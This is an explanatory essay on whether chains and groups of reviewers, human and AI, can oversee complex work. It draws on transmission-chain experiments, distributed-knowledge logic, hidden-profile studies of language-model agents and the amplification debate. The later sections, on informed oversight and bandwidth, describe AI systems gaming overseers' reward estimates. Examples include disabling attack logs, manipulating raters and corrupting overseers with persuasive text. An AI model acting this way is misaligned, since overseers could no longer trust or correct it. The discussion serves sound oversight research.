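Seventy students took part, in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the wheel's speed after every one. The next student in the chain received the last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid students both for their own wheels and for their successor's, so they had a reason to pass on something useful. Afterward each student took a what-if test, predicting for each of ten pairs of wheels which one would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

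The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time to cover the track from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum was around 154 meters per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the improvement still available after the first person. Scores on the test went from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47, so the fifth person understood no more than the first despite having a faster wheel. Pure guessing would give about 3.3, so the students did understand something.

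Students chose arrangements with the weight toward the top and the downhill side far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they had some useful intuitions about how to get a wheel moving. The chains improved while the students' understanding remained partial.

In 14 further chains, each person could also write a short theory for the next. Speeds still rose at about the same rate and test scores barely changed, although the last people in these chains did slightly better than the last people in the others. Many of the theories weren't much use. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 18 got a theory that mentioned neither of the two relevant factors, 32 got one that mentioned a single factor, and only six got one that mentioned both.

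People who read the partial theory that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On the test, they did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the center of mass. People who read a theory about the center of mass showed the opposite pattern. This was probably because neither group built the wheels that would have shown them the effect of the other factor. Students with no theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same lopsided scores as the first group. The gain on one factor roughly cancelled the loss on the other, but there were only two factors. Someone reviewing a large program is closer to dealing with dozens, and a note about one of them would probably hurt their overall understanding more than it helped.

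Reviewers in a chain pass on notes of this kind. If the first reviewer of the infusion pump writes that the main risk is in the dose calculation, the next one may spend her time on that and never check the clock.

*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect directly. The researchers gave 160 people one of four theories at random and gave another 40 people none. One of the four, that the wheel goes faster if the horizontal weights are closer to the axle than the vertical ones, was useless. After five tries with accurate speeds, 30% of the people given this theory still put it forward as their own, compared with nobody in the group without a theory. The people given the useless theory had tried about as many different wheels as everyone else, but mostly wheels that fitted what they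 had read.

In the same experiment, 45% of the people who received the correct theory could state it at the end, while none of the 40 people without a theory worked it out. So people can pass understanding along a chain in writing. But recipients couldn't tell in advance which theories to trust. When they could change their first design after reading the theory, 43% of those with the correct theory did so, compared with 35% of those with the useless one, a difference small enough to be chance.

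### Did understanding really stay flat?

Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon thought the test was at fault. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that "no difference" was always the wrong answer. Students who assumed that the three answers were equally common might have chosen it a third of the time. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

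A flaw that costs everyone points would not, by itself, hide a rise in scores from the first person to the fifth. But it does make a ten-question test less sensitive, and the Lyon tests were longer. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, kept the original ten pairs but dropped the "no difference" option. They ran 18 chains in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels got faster again, but test scores rose only slightly, and people with higher scores didn't build faster wheels. So removing the option doesn't seem to be enough to produce the Lyon result.

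The written theories in Gothenburg did improve over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues take this as a sign of real understanding. They argue that the what-if test misses it because participants practice building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them, which is a different skill. That complaint is fair, but everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory and could get a good score by passing on a slightly better version of it. An explanation is easier to inherit than the ability to pass a what-if test, and the chains made little progress on that test.

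Högberg and colleagues also object more broadly that the experiment measures people's behavior and not their cognition. Participants set the weights with sliders on a screen and never touched the wheel. Some didn't notice at first the real wheel in front of them. The criticism weakens any claim about how early humans came to make bows and kayaks, which is what the Lille team was interested in. It matters less for oversight, where behavior is usually all that anyone can test. Still, a flat score on ten questions can't establish that people's thinking didn't change.

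Derex and Boyd's original claim was fairly modest. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a reply to an earlier article by two of the Lyon researchers, they said they had never denied reasoning a role and had claimed only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in anyone's understanding. *Cultural evolution* (2021) offers some support from outside the laboratory. It says a study of the Hadza, a foraging people who hunt with bows, suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without *complete* causal understanding. The same seems roughly true of the wheel. The Lyon result makes it doubtful that understanding generally stays flat, but performance can clearly improve faster than understanding does.

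### What happens without a stopwatch

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, say that improvement without accurate causal understanding requires only that people selectively copy successful solutions. To do that, they need some way to tell which solutions succeeded. In the wheel experiments, a timer accurately measured every descent, so nobody had to judge whether a wheel was any good. In the terms used earlier, the timer gave the chains good evidence that their wheels were fast.

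The participants' own judgment would have been a poor replacement for the timer. On the Lille test, they chose correctly for fewer than half of the pairs. In the 2025 experiment, 27 of the 40 people without a theory started with an explanation that missed both relevant factors. If we removed the timer and asked each person to pass on the two wheels that looked fastest to them, the chain would still select wheels, but based on the judgment of people who are often mistaken. The wheels might get a little better, since people do beat guessing, but nobody in the chain could tell whether they had.

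Even a genuine measurement can be less helpful than the one in Lille. Derex and colleagues note that most real technologies give noisy feedback, which makes arbitrary solutions more likely to persist, and their participants kept a useless theory even with clean feedback. The crews also had measurements. Pilots can see their actual airspeed, and the navigator's three lines come from real landmarks.

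Some oversight pipelines are in a similar position. A relay of programmers can at least run the code they pass along, and the hospital can simulate its pump. But a measurement covers only the conditions in which it was taken. If none of the simulated nights includes a clock reset, the programmers could keep raising the pump's score without fixing the double dose. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general point that a technique copied without its reasons can keep working as long as the situation stays the same. People who have to adapt the technique will often need to know why it worked.

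In other pipelines, reviewers have to decide before anyone can measure the result. If an AI writes a contract of several thousand pages or recommends an economic policy, the reviewers may not find out for years whether it was any good, if they ever do. The wheel experiment is very little evidence that such a pipeline works, because the wheel chains improved by using measurements, while these reviewers have only each other's opinions. Each version may please the next reviewer more than the last one did without being better. Cross-checks like those in the cockpit would still catch a reviewer who misread a colleague's note, but not a mistake in the note itself. To catch that, somebody has to be able to assess the reasons given for the work. Otherwise, the pipeline needs a record of how well such reviewers have done on similar cases where the truth eventually came out, and it is not obvious which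 cases count as similar when nobody has checked that kind of work before.

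## When does knowledge scattered across a group reach its decision?

Between them, the three pump reviewers had all the facts needed to predict the double dose before they met. Facts can stay scattered like this for a long time without affecting what a group decides. Logicians have defined exactly what a group in this position knows, and since the 1980s psychologists have measured how often such groups put their facts together. AI researchers now run the same test on groups of language models.

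### Distributed knowledge

Logicians often describe knowledge using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every world she can't rule out. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a claim if someone who knew everything its members know would know the claim. That person could rule out any world that at least one member can rule out, so the group has distributed knowledge of a claim when it is true in every world that no member can rule out. In symbols, if Wᵢ is the set of worlds that member i can't rule out, the claim must be true throughout W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ. Adding a member can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so it never reduces the group's distributed knowledge.

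In the smallest case, one member knows p and another knows that p implies q. For the pump, let p be "a reset can make the clock show the same hour twice" and let q be "a reset can cause a double dose". The clock reviewer knows p. The dose reviewer knows only that *if* the clock shows the same hour twice, the patient gets two doses. That leaves four possible worlds to consider:

| Same hour twice (p)? | Double dose (q)? | Who can rule this world out? |
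|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Yes | No | The dose reviewer |
| No | Yes | The clock reviewer |
| No | No | The clock reviewer |

The clock reviewer can't rule out the second world, where there is no double dose, so she doesn't know q. The dose reviewer can't rule out the fourth, so she doesn't know it either. But the first world is the only one that neither can rule out, and q is true there, so the pair has distributed knowledge of a double dose even though neither reviewer knows about it.

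Common knowledge is much more demanding. Everyone has to know the claim, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and their father announces that at least one child is. Both already knew that, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because for all she could tell, he was the only muddy one. After the announcement, the father asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, and both say no. Alice can now work out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes.

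Between distributed knowledge and common knowledge are facts that one member knows and facts that all of them know. A pipeline rarely needs common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses prove is, strictly speaking, unattainable in practical computer networks. If any reviewer can stop the release of the pump, only one of them needs to learn about the double dose. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to somebody knowing the fact "fact discovery".

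### Why talking may not be enough

Distributed knowledge describes a group's situation before anyone speaks, so it can include claims that some members could never learn by communicating. In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016), Ågotnes and Wáng therefore consider it a misconception to describe distributed knowledge as what the members would know if they could communicate, as *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) does. Suppose the clock reviewer knows that the pump is faulty and that the dose reviewer doesn't know it. The pair then has distributed knowledge of the claim "the pump is faulty and the dose reviewer doesn't know it". The dose reviewer can never know that claim, because its second half becomes false as soon as she hears it. Ågotnes and Wáng introduce a separate operator for what is true after the members have shared everything.

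That problem only affects claims about who knows what. *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) describes a deeper one: a group can have distributed knowledge of something that doesn't follow from the sentences its members know. Its counterexample has two people, six possible worlds and a single basic sentence, q. In one of these worlds, both people know exactly the same sentences, and q doesn't follow from them. Yet they have distributed knowledge of q, because q is true in every world that neither of them can rule out. Each can rule out worlds that the other can't, but their language has no sentence that expresses the difference. The paper also shows that two further conditions on the possible worlds are enough to prevent such cases.

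As a rough analogy, suppose two nurses have each heard a pump make an odd noise. One noise rules out some of the dangerous explanations and the other rules out the rest, so together the nurses have enough information to know that the pump is safe. But if all either can say is "I heard something and I can't tell whether the pump is safe", they could talk all night without learning that it is. A review form with only "pass" and "fail" on it has the same limitation. The clock reviewer can't use it to report that the same hour may occur twice.

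The logic also assumes that people believe nothing false, always know what they do and don't know, and know everything that follows from what they know. By this standard, anyone who had read the pump's entire source code would know about the double dose, and anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know how to play it perfectly. Distributed knowledge therefore means that the information is somewhere in the pipeline. It doesn't show that real people and models will work out what the information implies in the time available.

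### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile experiment, which tests this, in 1985. The facts that every member knows favor the wrong choice, and the right choice becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each alone knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple version with three judges. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, which no other judge knows. So every judge sees three strengths and two weaknesses for B, and two strengths and three weaknesses for A. If they only compare their favorites, they will agree on B at once.

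Stasser and Titus attributed failures in such tasks partly to biased sampling, in which a group is more likely to discuss a shared fact because more people can mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a group of four has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of hearing a fact that all four know, but a 30% chance of hearing one that only a single member knows.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups whose facts were divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the facts. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, and they didn't necessarily decide better, even though in principle they have at least as much distributed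 knowledge.

Motivation doesn't seem to be the main problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave group members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, yet the groups still picked the worse option most of the time. Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people their own facts about job candidates and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. These people didn't have to pool information or face group pressure, but they hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's explanation is that people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. This suggests that a reviewer in a chain who first forms an opinion from her own part may read the other reports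 too late for them to change her mind.

Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, proposed that groups overlook less when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. An oversight pipeline can sometimes encourage this belief by asking reviewers for a sequence of events that would overdose a patient, instead of asking whether the pump is acceptable. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but with more ill feeling. The benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that groups need to discuss and process information intensively and without bias. A rule that makes people disclose their facts addresses only part of this requirement.

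### The same test on language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that an upstream dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together they can work out that the bridge will flood and that the fire has closed the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. The conclusions about the bridge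 and the tunnel each combine facts from two leaders, as in the double-dose example.

Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat, and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often members chose correctly:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
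| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

On the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely without them, though this did not guarantee that discussion would fail.

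The agents mostly failed to bring up their facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the researchers put everything each agent knew into its first message. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that people, by contrast, did badly even after full disclosure. Asking the agents to share everything was much less effective than forcing them to, and brought accuracy on three tasks to only 46.7%. A simple procedure worked better, with GPT-4.1 groups scoring 80.0%. Over two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summarized the evidence before voting.

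Discussion helped less in larger groups. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the decline wasn't steady and the larger groups had different tasks. HiddenBench is also an easy test of combining facts once agents have shared them, because there are only a few sentences to combine. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents each hold part of a larger dataset and have to compute a joint answer. They exchange information but combine it badly, and their performance collapses as tasks and teams grow.

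Managing a group's discussion better can greatly improve its decisions. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that tracks disagreement, repetition and new evidence, then decides what should happen next, such as asking the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. The controller never answers the question itself. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, a version with fixed rules averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents went from 43% to 100%. So the reviewers in an oversight pipeline may already be good enough, and the weak point may be how the pipeline chooses which of them to ask.

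### What reaches the person who decides

A controller that seeks out rare facts suits HiddenBench particularly well, because there the rare facts are the ones that favor the right answer. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model chose correctly on HiddenBench tasks 91% of the time when it read only the facts held by single agents, and 6% of the time when it read only the shared facts. The rule "keep what few people said" would therefore look excellent when tested on this benchmark.

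Imel and colleagues wrote 480 tasks in which they varied who held the facts for the right option, the facts for a tempting wrong one and the irrelevant facts. A model then decided from a short summary. When the summary kept the rarest facts, two small models were right 64% and 63% of the time, about the same as when it kept facts at random. Keeping the relevant facts raised this to 73% and 75%, roughly what they scored with all the facts. But in the classic hidden profile, keeping relevant facts did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping rare ones, because the facts that favor the wrong option are relevant too. In one task, a supplier has never failed an electrical safety inspection but took nine days to respond to urgent repair requests. A summary that mentions only the inspections is accurate and relevant but can still lead to the wrong decision. Someone at the end of a review chain can't detect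 the omission by checking whether each line of the summary is true.

The models also gave extra weight to facts that the summary attributed to several agents. Removing the attributions raised accuracy in the classic hidden profile by 13 to 24 points. The extra weight makes sense when several people have checked a fact independently, but here the experimenters had given everyone the same fact. A manager who reads "confirmed by four reviewers" has the same problem, since all four may have copied the claim from one specification. In unscripted discussions, most of the loss happened before anyone wrote a summary. Models that read the full transcript made worse decisions than models with no notes.

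*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. It identified a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer to each problem, then compared one model that had all these facts with a team whose members had one each. Across eight models, the team's success rate was 22.9 points lower. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in the source documents, for example by spotting one payment to a worker among the records for a tax calculation. Reviewers in a pipeline usually face both difficulties, because nobody marks the important line of code for them.

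Park and colleagues also found that a team can hear too little from its members or too much. In some teams, a coordinator chose who spoke and what to ask them. In financial problems where one participant held nearly all the facts, the coordinator often asked for only some of them. Teams whose participants spoke in turn outscored coordinated teams by 31 points on these problems, compared with 18 points when each participant held one fact. The coordinated teams' extra disadvantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinator's questions with a simple invitation to contribute. The coordinating program in the pump case could miss facts in the same way if it asks the alarm reviewer whether the alarm works but never asks what the alarm ignores.

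Hearing from everybody can be just as bad. In a set of tax problems, one participant again had nearly all the facts, but there was no coordinator and all participants replied at once. Giving long documents to the participants with no relevant facts cut the success rate from 69.7% to 22.5%, because they then said a lot that was irrelevant. Deleting their messages brought it back to 68.9%. In general, the best way to run the discussion depended on how the facts were spread across the team. The designer of an oversight pipeline seldom knows how they will be spread, so she will have to choose a procedure partly by guesswork or test several on cases where she has planted a fault.

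### When a rule combines the verdicts

Many pipelines pass on verdicts instead of facts and combine them by a fixed rule. Suppose three reviewers assess a scientific report, which stands only if its data and its method are both sound:

| | Are the data sound? | Is the method sound? | Does the report stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
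| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority opinions are inconsistent even though each reviewer's own opinions are consistent. Boyd's fire investigators, who disagreed about the wire and the vent, were in the same position. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, describes two rules for resolving the inconsistency. A premise-driven rule takes separate votes on the data and the method and derives the conclusion from the results, so the report passes. A conclusion-driven rule counts only the reviewers' overall verdicts, so the report fails.

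A pipeline that splits up the work has usually made this choice already. If each reviewer sees only the data or only the method, there are no overall verdicts to count, so the premise-driven rule is the only one available. That rule can approve a report that every reviewer would reject. If there is a third requirement, that the statistics are sound, and each of three reviewers rejects a different requirement, then each requirement passes by two votes to one and the pipeline approves the report.

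Neither rule is always more accurate. Suppose each reviewer is right about each of the two original requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the report is sound, the premise-driven rule accepts it 80% of the time and the conclusion-driven rule 70%. If the data are sound but the method is flawed, the premise-driven rule wrongly accepts the report 9% of the time and the conclusion-driven rule 7%. Because the premise-driven rule accepts more reports in both cases, a hospital that is more worried about approving a bad pump than about delaying a good one might prefer the conclusion-driven rule.

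Goldman explains List and Pettit's proof that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgments while accepting any set of consistent individual opinions, giving everyone equal weight and deciding every claim in the same way. The premise-driven rule gives up the last requirement, because it puts the premises to a vote and derives the conclusion from them. Pettit thinks that groups which keep their judgments consistent over time, even against the views of most members, count as thinkers in their own right. But a spreadsheet could apply the premise-driven rule to the three reviewers' votes without being able to explain the report or answer a what-if question about it.

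Goldman doubts that votes should have equal weight when the aim is to find the truth. In his example, a weather bureau has two forecasters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better forecasters alone. The best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two better forecasters when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't. Teams of language models often fail to defer like this. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), they tend to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and they underperform by 6.3% to 41.1% even when the expert is identified. However, compromising also makes it harder for a malicious member to mislead them.

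Weighting votes helps only if somebody knows in advance who is likely to be right, and a lone dissenter may be right because of something she has seen. Suppose Reviewer B rejected the data because she noticed a sensor had failed halfway through the experiment. The others don't know this, so the data pass by two votes to one. If the pipeline had sent them her reason before they voted, they could have checked the sensor log.

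## Do good judgment and understanding of the parts carry over to the whole?

All three pump reviewers want patients to get the right dose, but they didn't prevent the double dose because none of them could foresee it. A large oversight pipeline could have the same problem if its thousands of members all meant well but none could follow the work as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that amplification has this problem, and Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, replies point by point. They are arguing about alignment. A person or AI system is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants.

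### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what amplification would look like before training condensed it into a single model. As Yudkowsky recalls, Christiano described people who each live for one day, phone one another, and have no idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment.

Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky thinks the room in the Chinese room thought experiment can understand Chinese even if the man inside can't. If he is right, what is true of the parts may not be true of the whole, so a bureaucracy may not mean well even if its members do.

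He also explains why it wouldn't. In his view, an agent's alignment applies to what the agent understands. The man in the room may love dumplings, but he can't use the room to order any, because he doesn't know which symbols mean dumplings. Letting him break the rules now and then wouldn't help, since he wouldn't know when to break them. Similarly, kind people who each carry out one step of a huge calculation can't steer it away from harm if they don't know what it is for.

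This argument shows only that the members' kindness is no evidence that the bureaucracy will avoid harm, not that it will do harm. It also depends on nobody having an overview. One commenter on the exchange points out that ordinary companies seem only moderately misaligned, and suggests that this is because executives roughly understand the whole, even though they rely on managers for the details.

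### Inventing a method in one-day shifts

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that amplification couldn't do. Yudkowsky's answer was inventing Hessian-free optimization, a neural network training method that was already going out of use.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it makes smaller errors. The slope of the error tells you which way to move each parameter, but not how far, because the slope changes as you move. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how moving any one parameter changes the slope for every other. For a network with a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries (1,000,000²), far too many to be practical. If g is the list of slopes and H is the table, a good step s satisfies Hs = −g. Hessian-free methods find an approximate s without ever writing out H. They only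 need to know what H does to particular directions v, and they can estimate that by calculating the slopes at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε

Here w is the current list of parameters and ε is a small number.

In Yudkowsky's challenge, the system consists of copies of one agent, each of which runs for at most a day. The agent starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, which leaves no time for calculus. He picked a task involving Hessian-free optimization because it has no everyday equivalent. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no picture of Hessian-free optimization that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. Even if there were one, he thinks such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

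The copies could easily *carry out* the method, since the formula above needs only subtraction and division once someone has supplied the slopes. They could even invent it by working through a program for an intelligent AI, one instruction at a time. Yudkowsky compares agents in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Both the invention and its alignment would then depend on the program.

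He adds that amplification has no outside measure of success. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by searching ahead, training a network to predict what the search would find, and searching again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who won, which kept the process on track. A stopwatch did the same for the wheel-building chains in Lille. An amplified human can be judged only by the conclusions that humans reach. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time to think.

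### Christiano's replies

Christiano agrees that most of these difficulties are real. But he says he never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select whatever scores best on some measure. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat.

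Suppose honest reviewers, organized in a tree, generate a million versions of pump software and pick the one they rate highest. Some versions will be good, and others will only look good. The more versions they generate, the more likely it is that the winner has flaws they can't see, even though none of them wants that. Yudkowsky expects worse from a system much smarter than its overseers, which he thinks would learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if ability can grow without it. He describes their disagreement as one about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and wants to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differ.

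In the comments, a reader doubts that people working in short stretches could do a year's worth of scientific reasoning. Christiano asks whether 100,000 scientists who each work for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader concedes they probably could, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add something. But the reader doesn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although they would have about 190 years of working time in total. They could do it only as "human transistors", each performing a tiny operation in a machine that none of them understands.

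Christiano replies that no one person has to understand a whole theory. If the theory says that reality is the only thing satisfying both condition A and condition B, one person can work with A and another with B. He says people can distribute anything they can formalize, including calculus, and that intuition is mainly a faster way to reach the same conclusions. This explains well how a group could use calculus, but it is less convincing about how a group could invent a theory, because before anyone has formalized it there are no conditions A and B to divide among people.

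Christiano himself raises the further problem that people who only follow the formal steps may not notice that a theory which predicts well is also working against them. He answers that such a theory must contain reasoning about how to subvert the system, so the tree can look for that reasoning, provided that understanding it is also a task the tree can divide.

He expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could break up tasks like Yudkowsky's without acting as transistors. Two years later, he wrote that progress had been much slower than he had hoped, although the views he had revised were mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. By then, Ought had tried some of the experiments with human participants.

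### Knowing what the AI knows

If good intentions don't carry over from the parts to the whole, an oversight pipeline needs something else to keep the AI behaving well. Christiano's program relied on informed oversight, meaning that the overseer knows what the system it oversees knows.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on the technical explainer site Arbital, describes the problem in terms of rewards. The overseer can't observe the true value of an AI agent's action, so it rewards the agent according to an estimate. If the agent can't tell where the estimates are wrong, the best it can do is aim for high true value, but if it can tell, it will earn more by choosing actions that the overseer overrates. This can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. For example, a professor who knows far more than her student may still give an A to an essay copied from a book she hasn't read.

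Suppose a hospital has an AI protect its computers and rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. The AI could stop attacks or disable the log that would record them, and the hospital would see no difference.

One remedy is to approve only actions that the overseer understands, but this would rule out some actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, an AI trained on millions of network records might block a certain kind of traffic because it has usually preceded trouble, even though no one can say why. A hospital that forbids such actions will be less safe than one that allows them, until the AI misuses that freedom. Asking the AI for explanations helps, but not everything it has learned from the records will fit into an explanation.

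In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposes making the overseer smarter than the AI and letting it see the AI's internal workings, for example through a second model that shares some of those workings and produces explanations. The smarter overseer has to come from amplification, so the plan requires a tree of people and models with at least as much knowledge as the AI it is judging.

### Universality

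Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define this requirement. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if, with only slightly more computing power than any computation it judges, it has beliefs at least as good as that computation's. You find out what the system believes by asking it. The computation may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behavior. For example, a chess program's moves may show that it "believes" Black is winning.

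The definition can't require the system to be more accurate about everything. If you learn that a pump passed yesterday's inspection, you should become more confident in it, even if it happens to be about to fail. You are better informed than before, but further from the truth. So Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer should follow. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼₁ for the tree's and 𝔼₂ for those of the computation it judges. The tree's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two believe,

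𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

Suppose the tree estimates that the pump will deliver 4 mg tonight and the AI estimates 8 mg. If the tree's beliefs dominate the AI's, someone who hears both estimates should expect 4 mg. If the AI's estimate should still move them toward 8 mg, the AI has knowledge that the tree lacks.

This is a demanding condition, partly because the tree can't ignore methods that work for unknown reasons. Suppose a computation searches through many small programs until it finds one that labels old photographs correctly, then applies that program to a new photograph. Its success on the old photographs is a reason to trust it on the new one, so the tree has to extract everything the program implies about the new photograph. That may be feasible if the program follows explicit rules, because the tree can check that the rules fit the old photographs, conclude that they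 are probably right, and apply them itself. It is much harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom and the tree has to work out that two people in it are arguing.

The definition also depends on the observer. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano presents the definition as preliminary and hopes a better one won't depend on the observer.

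A universal tree would do well on what-if tests because it would answer each question at least as well as the AI could. That would largely answer Yudkowsky's objection, since the tree's judgment would no longer depend on the intentions of people who can't see what is happening. Even so, the people in the tree might not understand the AI's work, because the definition covers only the answers that the tree gives as a whole. It also leaves open whether short-lived people with limited information can produce those answers.

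### Overseers who see almost nothing

How much the people in the tree can understand depends on how much they are allowed to read. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite list. She can forward longer material to others but can't look at it.

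The list is very restrictive. Christiano speculated that a list of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases (10,000²), 10²⁸ seven-word phrases and 10³² eight-word phrases, so even the larger list could not include every eight-word phrase.

This restriction is for security. A high-bandwidth overseer might read a text that turns her against her task, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. She could then pass it on, and a larger tree has more people who might fall for it first. If an overseer can receive only 10⁸ different messages, designers have some hope of verifying that none will corrupt her.

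But designers who know the overseer's response to every possible message could replace her with a table of those responses. Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth overseers can do only what a large collection of lookup tables could do. Such an overseer is in much the same position as Searle's man, except that she can read the language. In the pump case, the dose reviewer might receive "hour repeats" and reply "dose repeats". Those two messages are enough to reveal the double dose, as long as somebody has already set up the pipeline to check what happens when an hour repeats.

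Low-bandwidth overseers also can't use knowledge that applies only to a whole. A translator can usually notice the tone of a full sentence, but not when she sees only two words at a time. Christiano accepts that the tree would translate less well than a person, and suggests that it could learn to use outside translators safely. For pictures, he describes a game in which two debaters argue about whether a photograph shows a cat. One points to the ears, then to two lines that meet at about 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After playing three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. That suggests a tree could classify pictures, though quite differently from how people see them, and three rounds is very little evidence.

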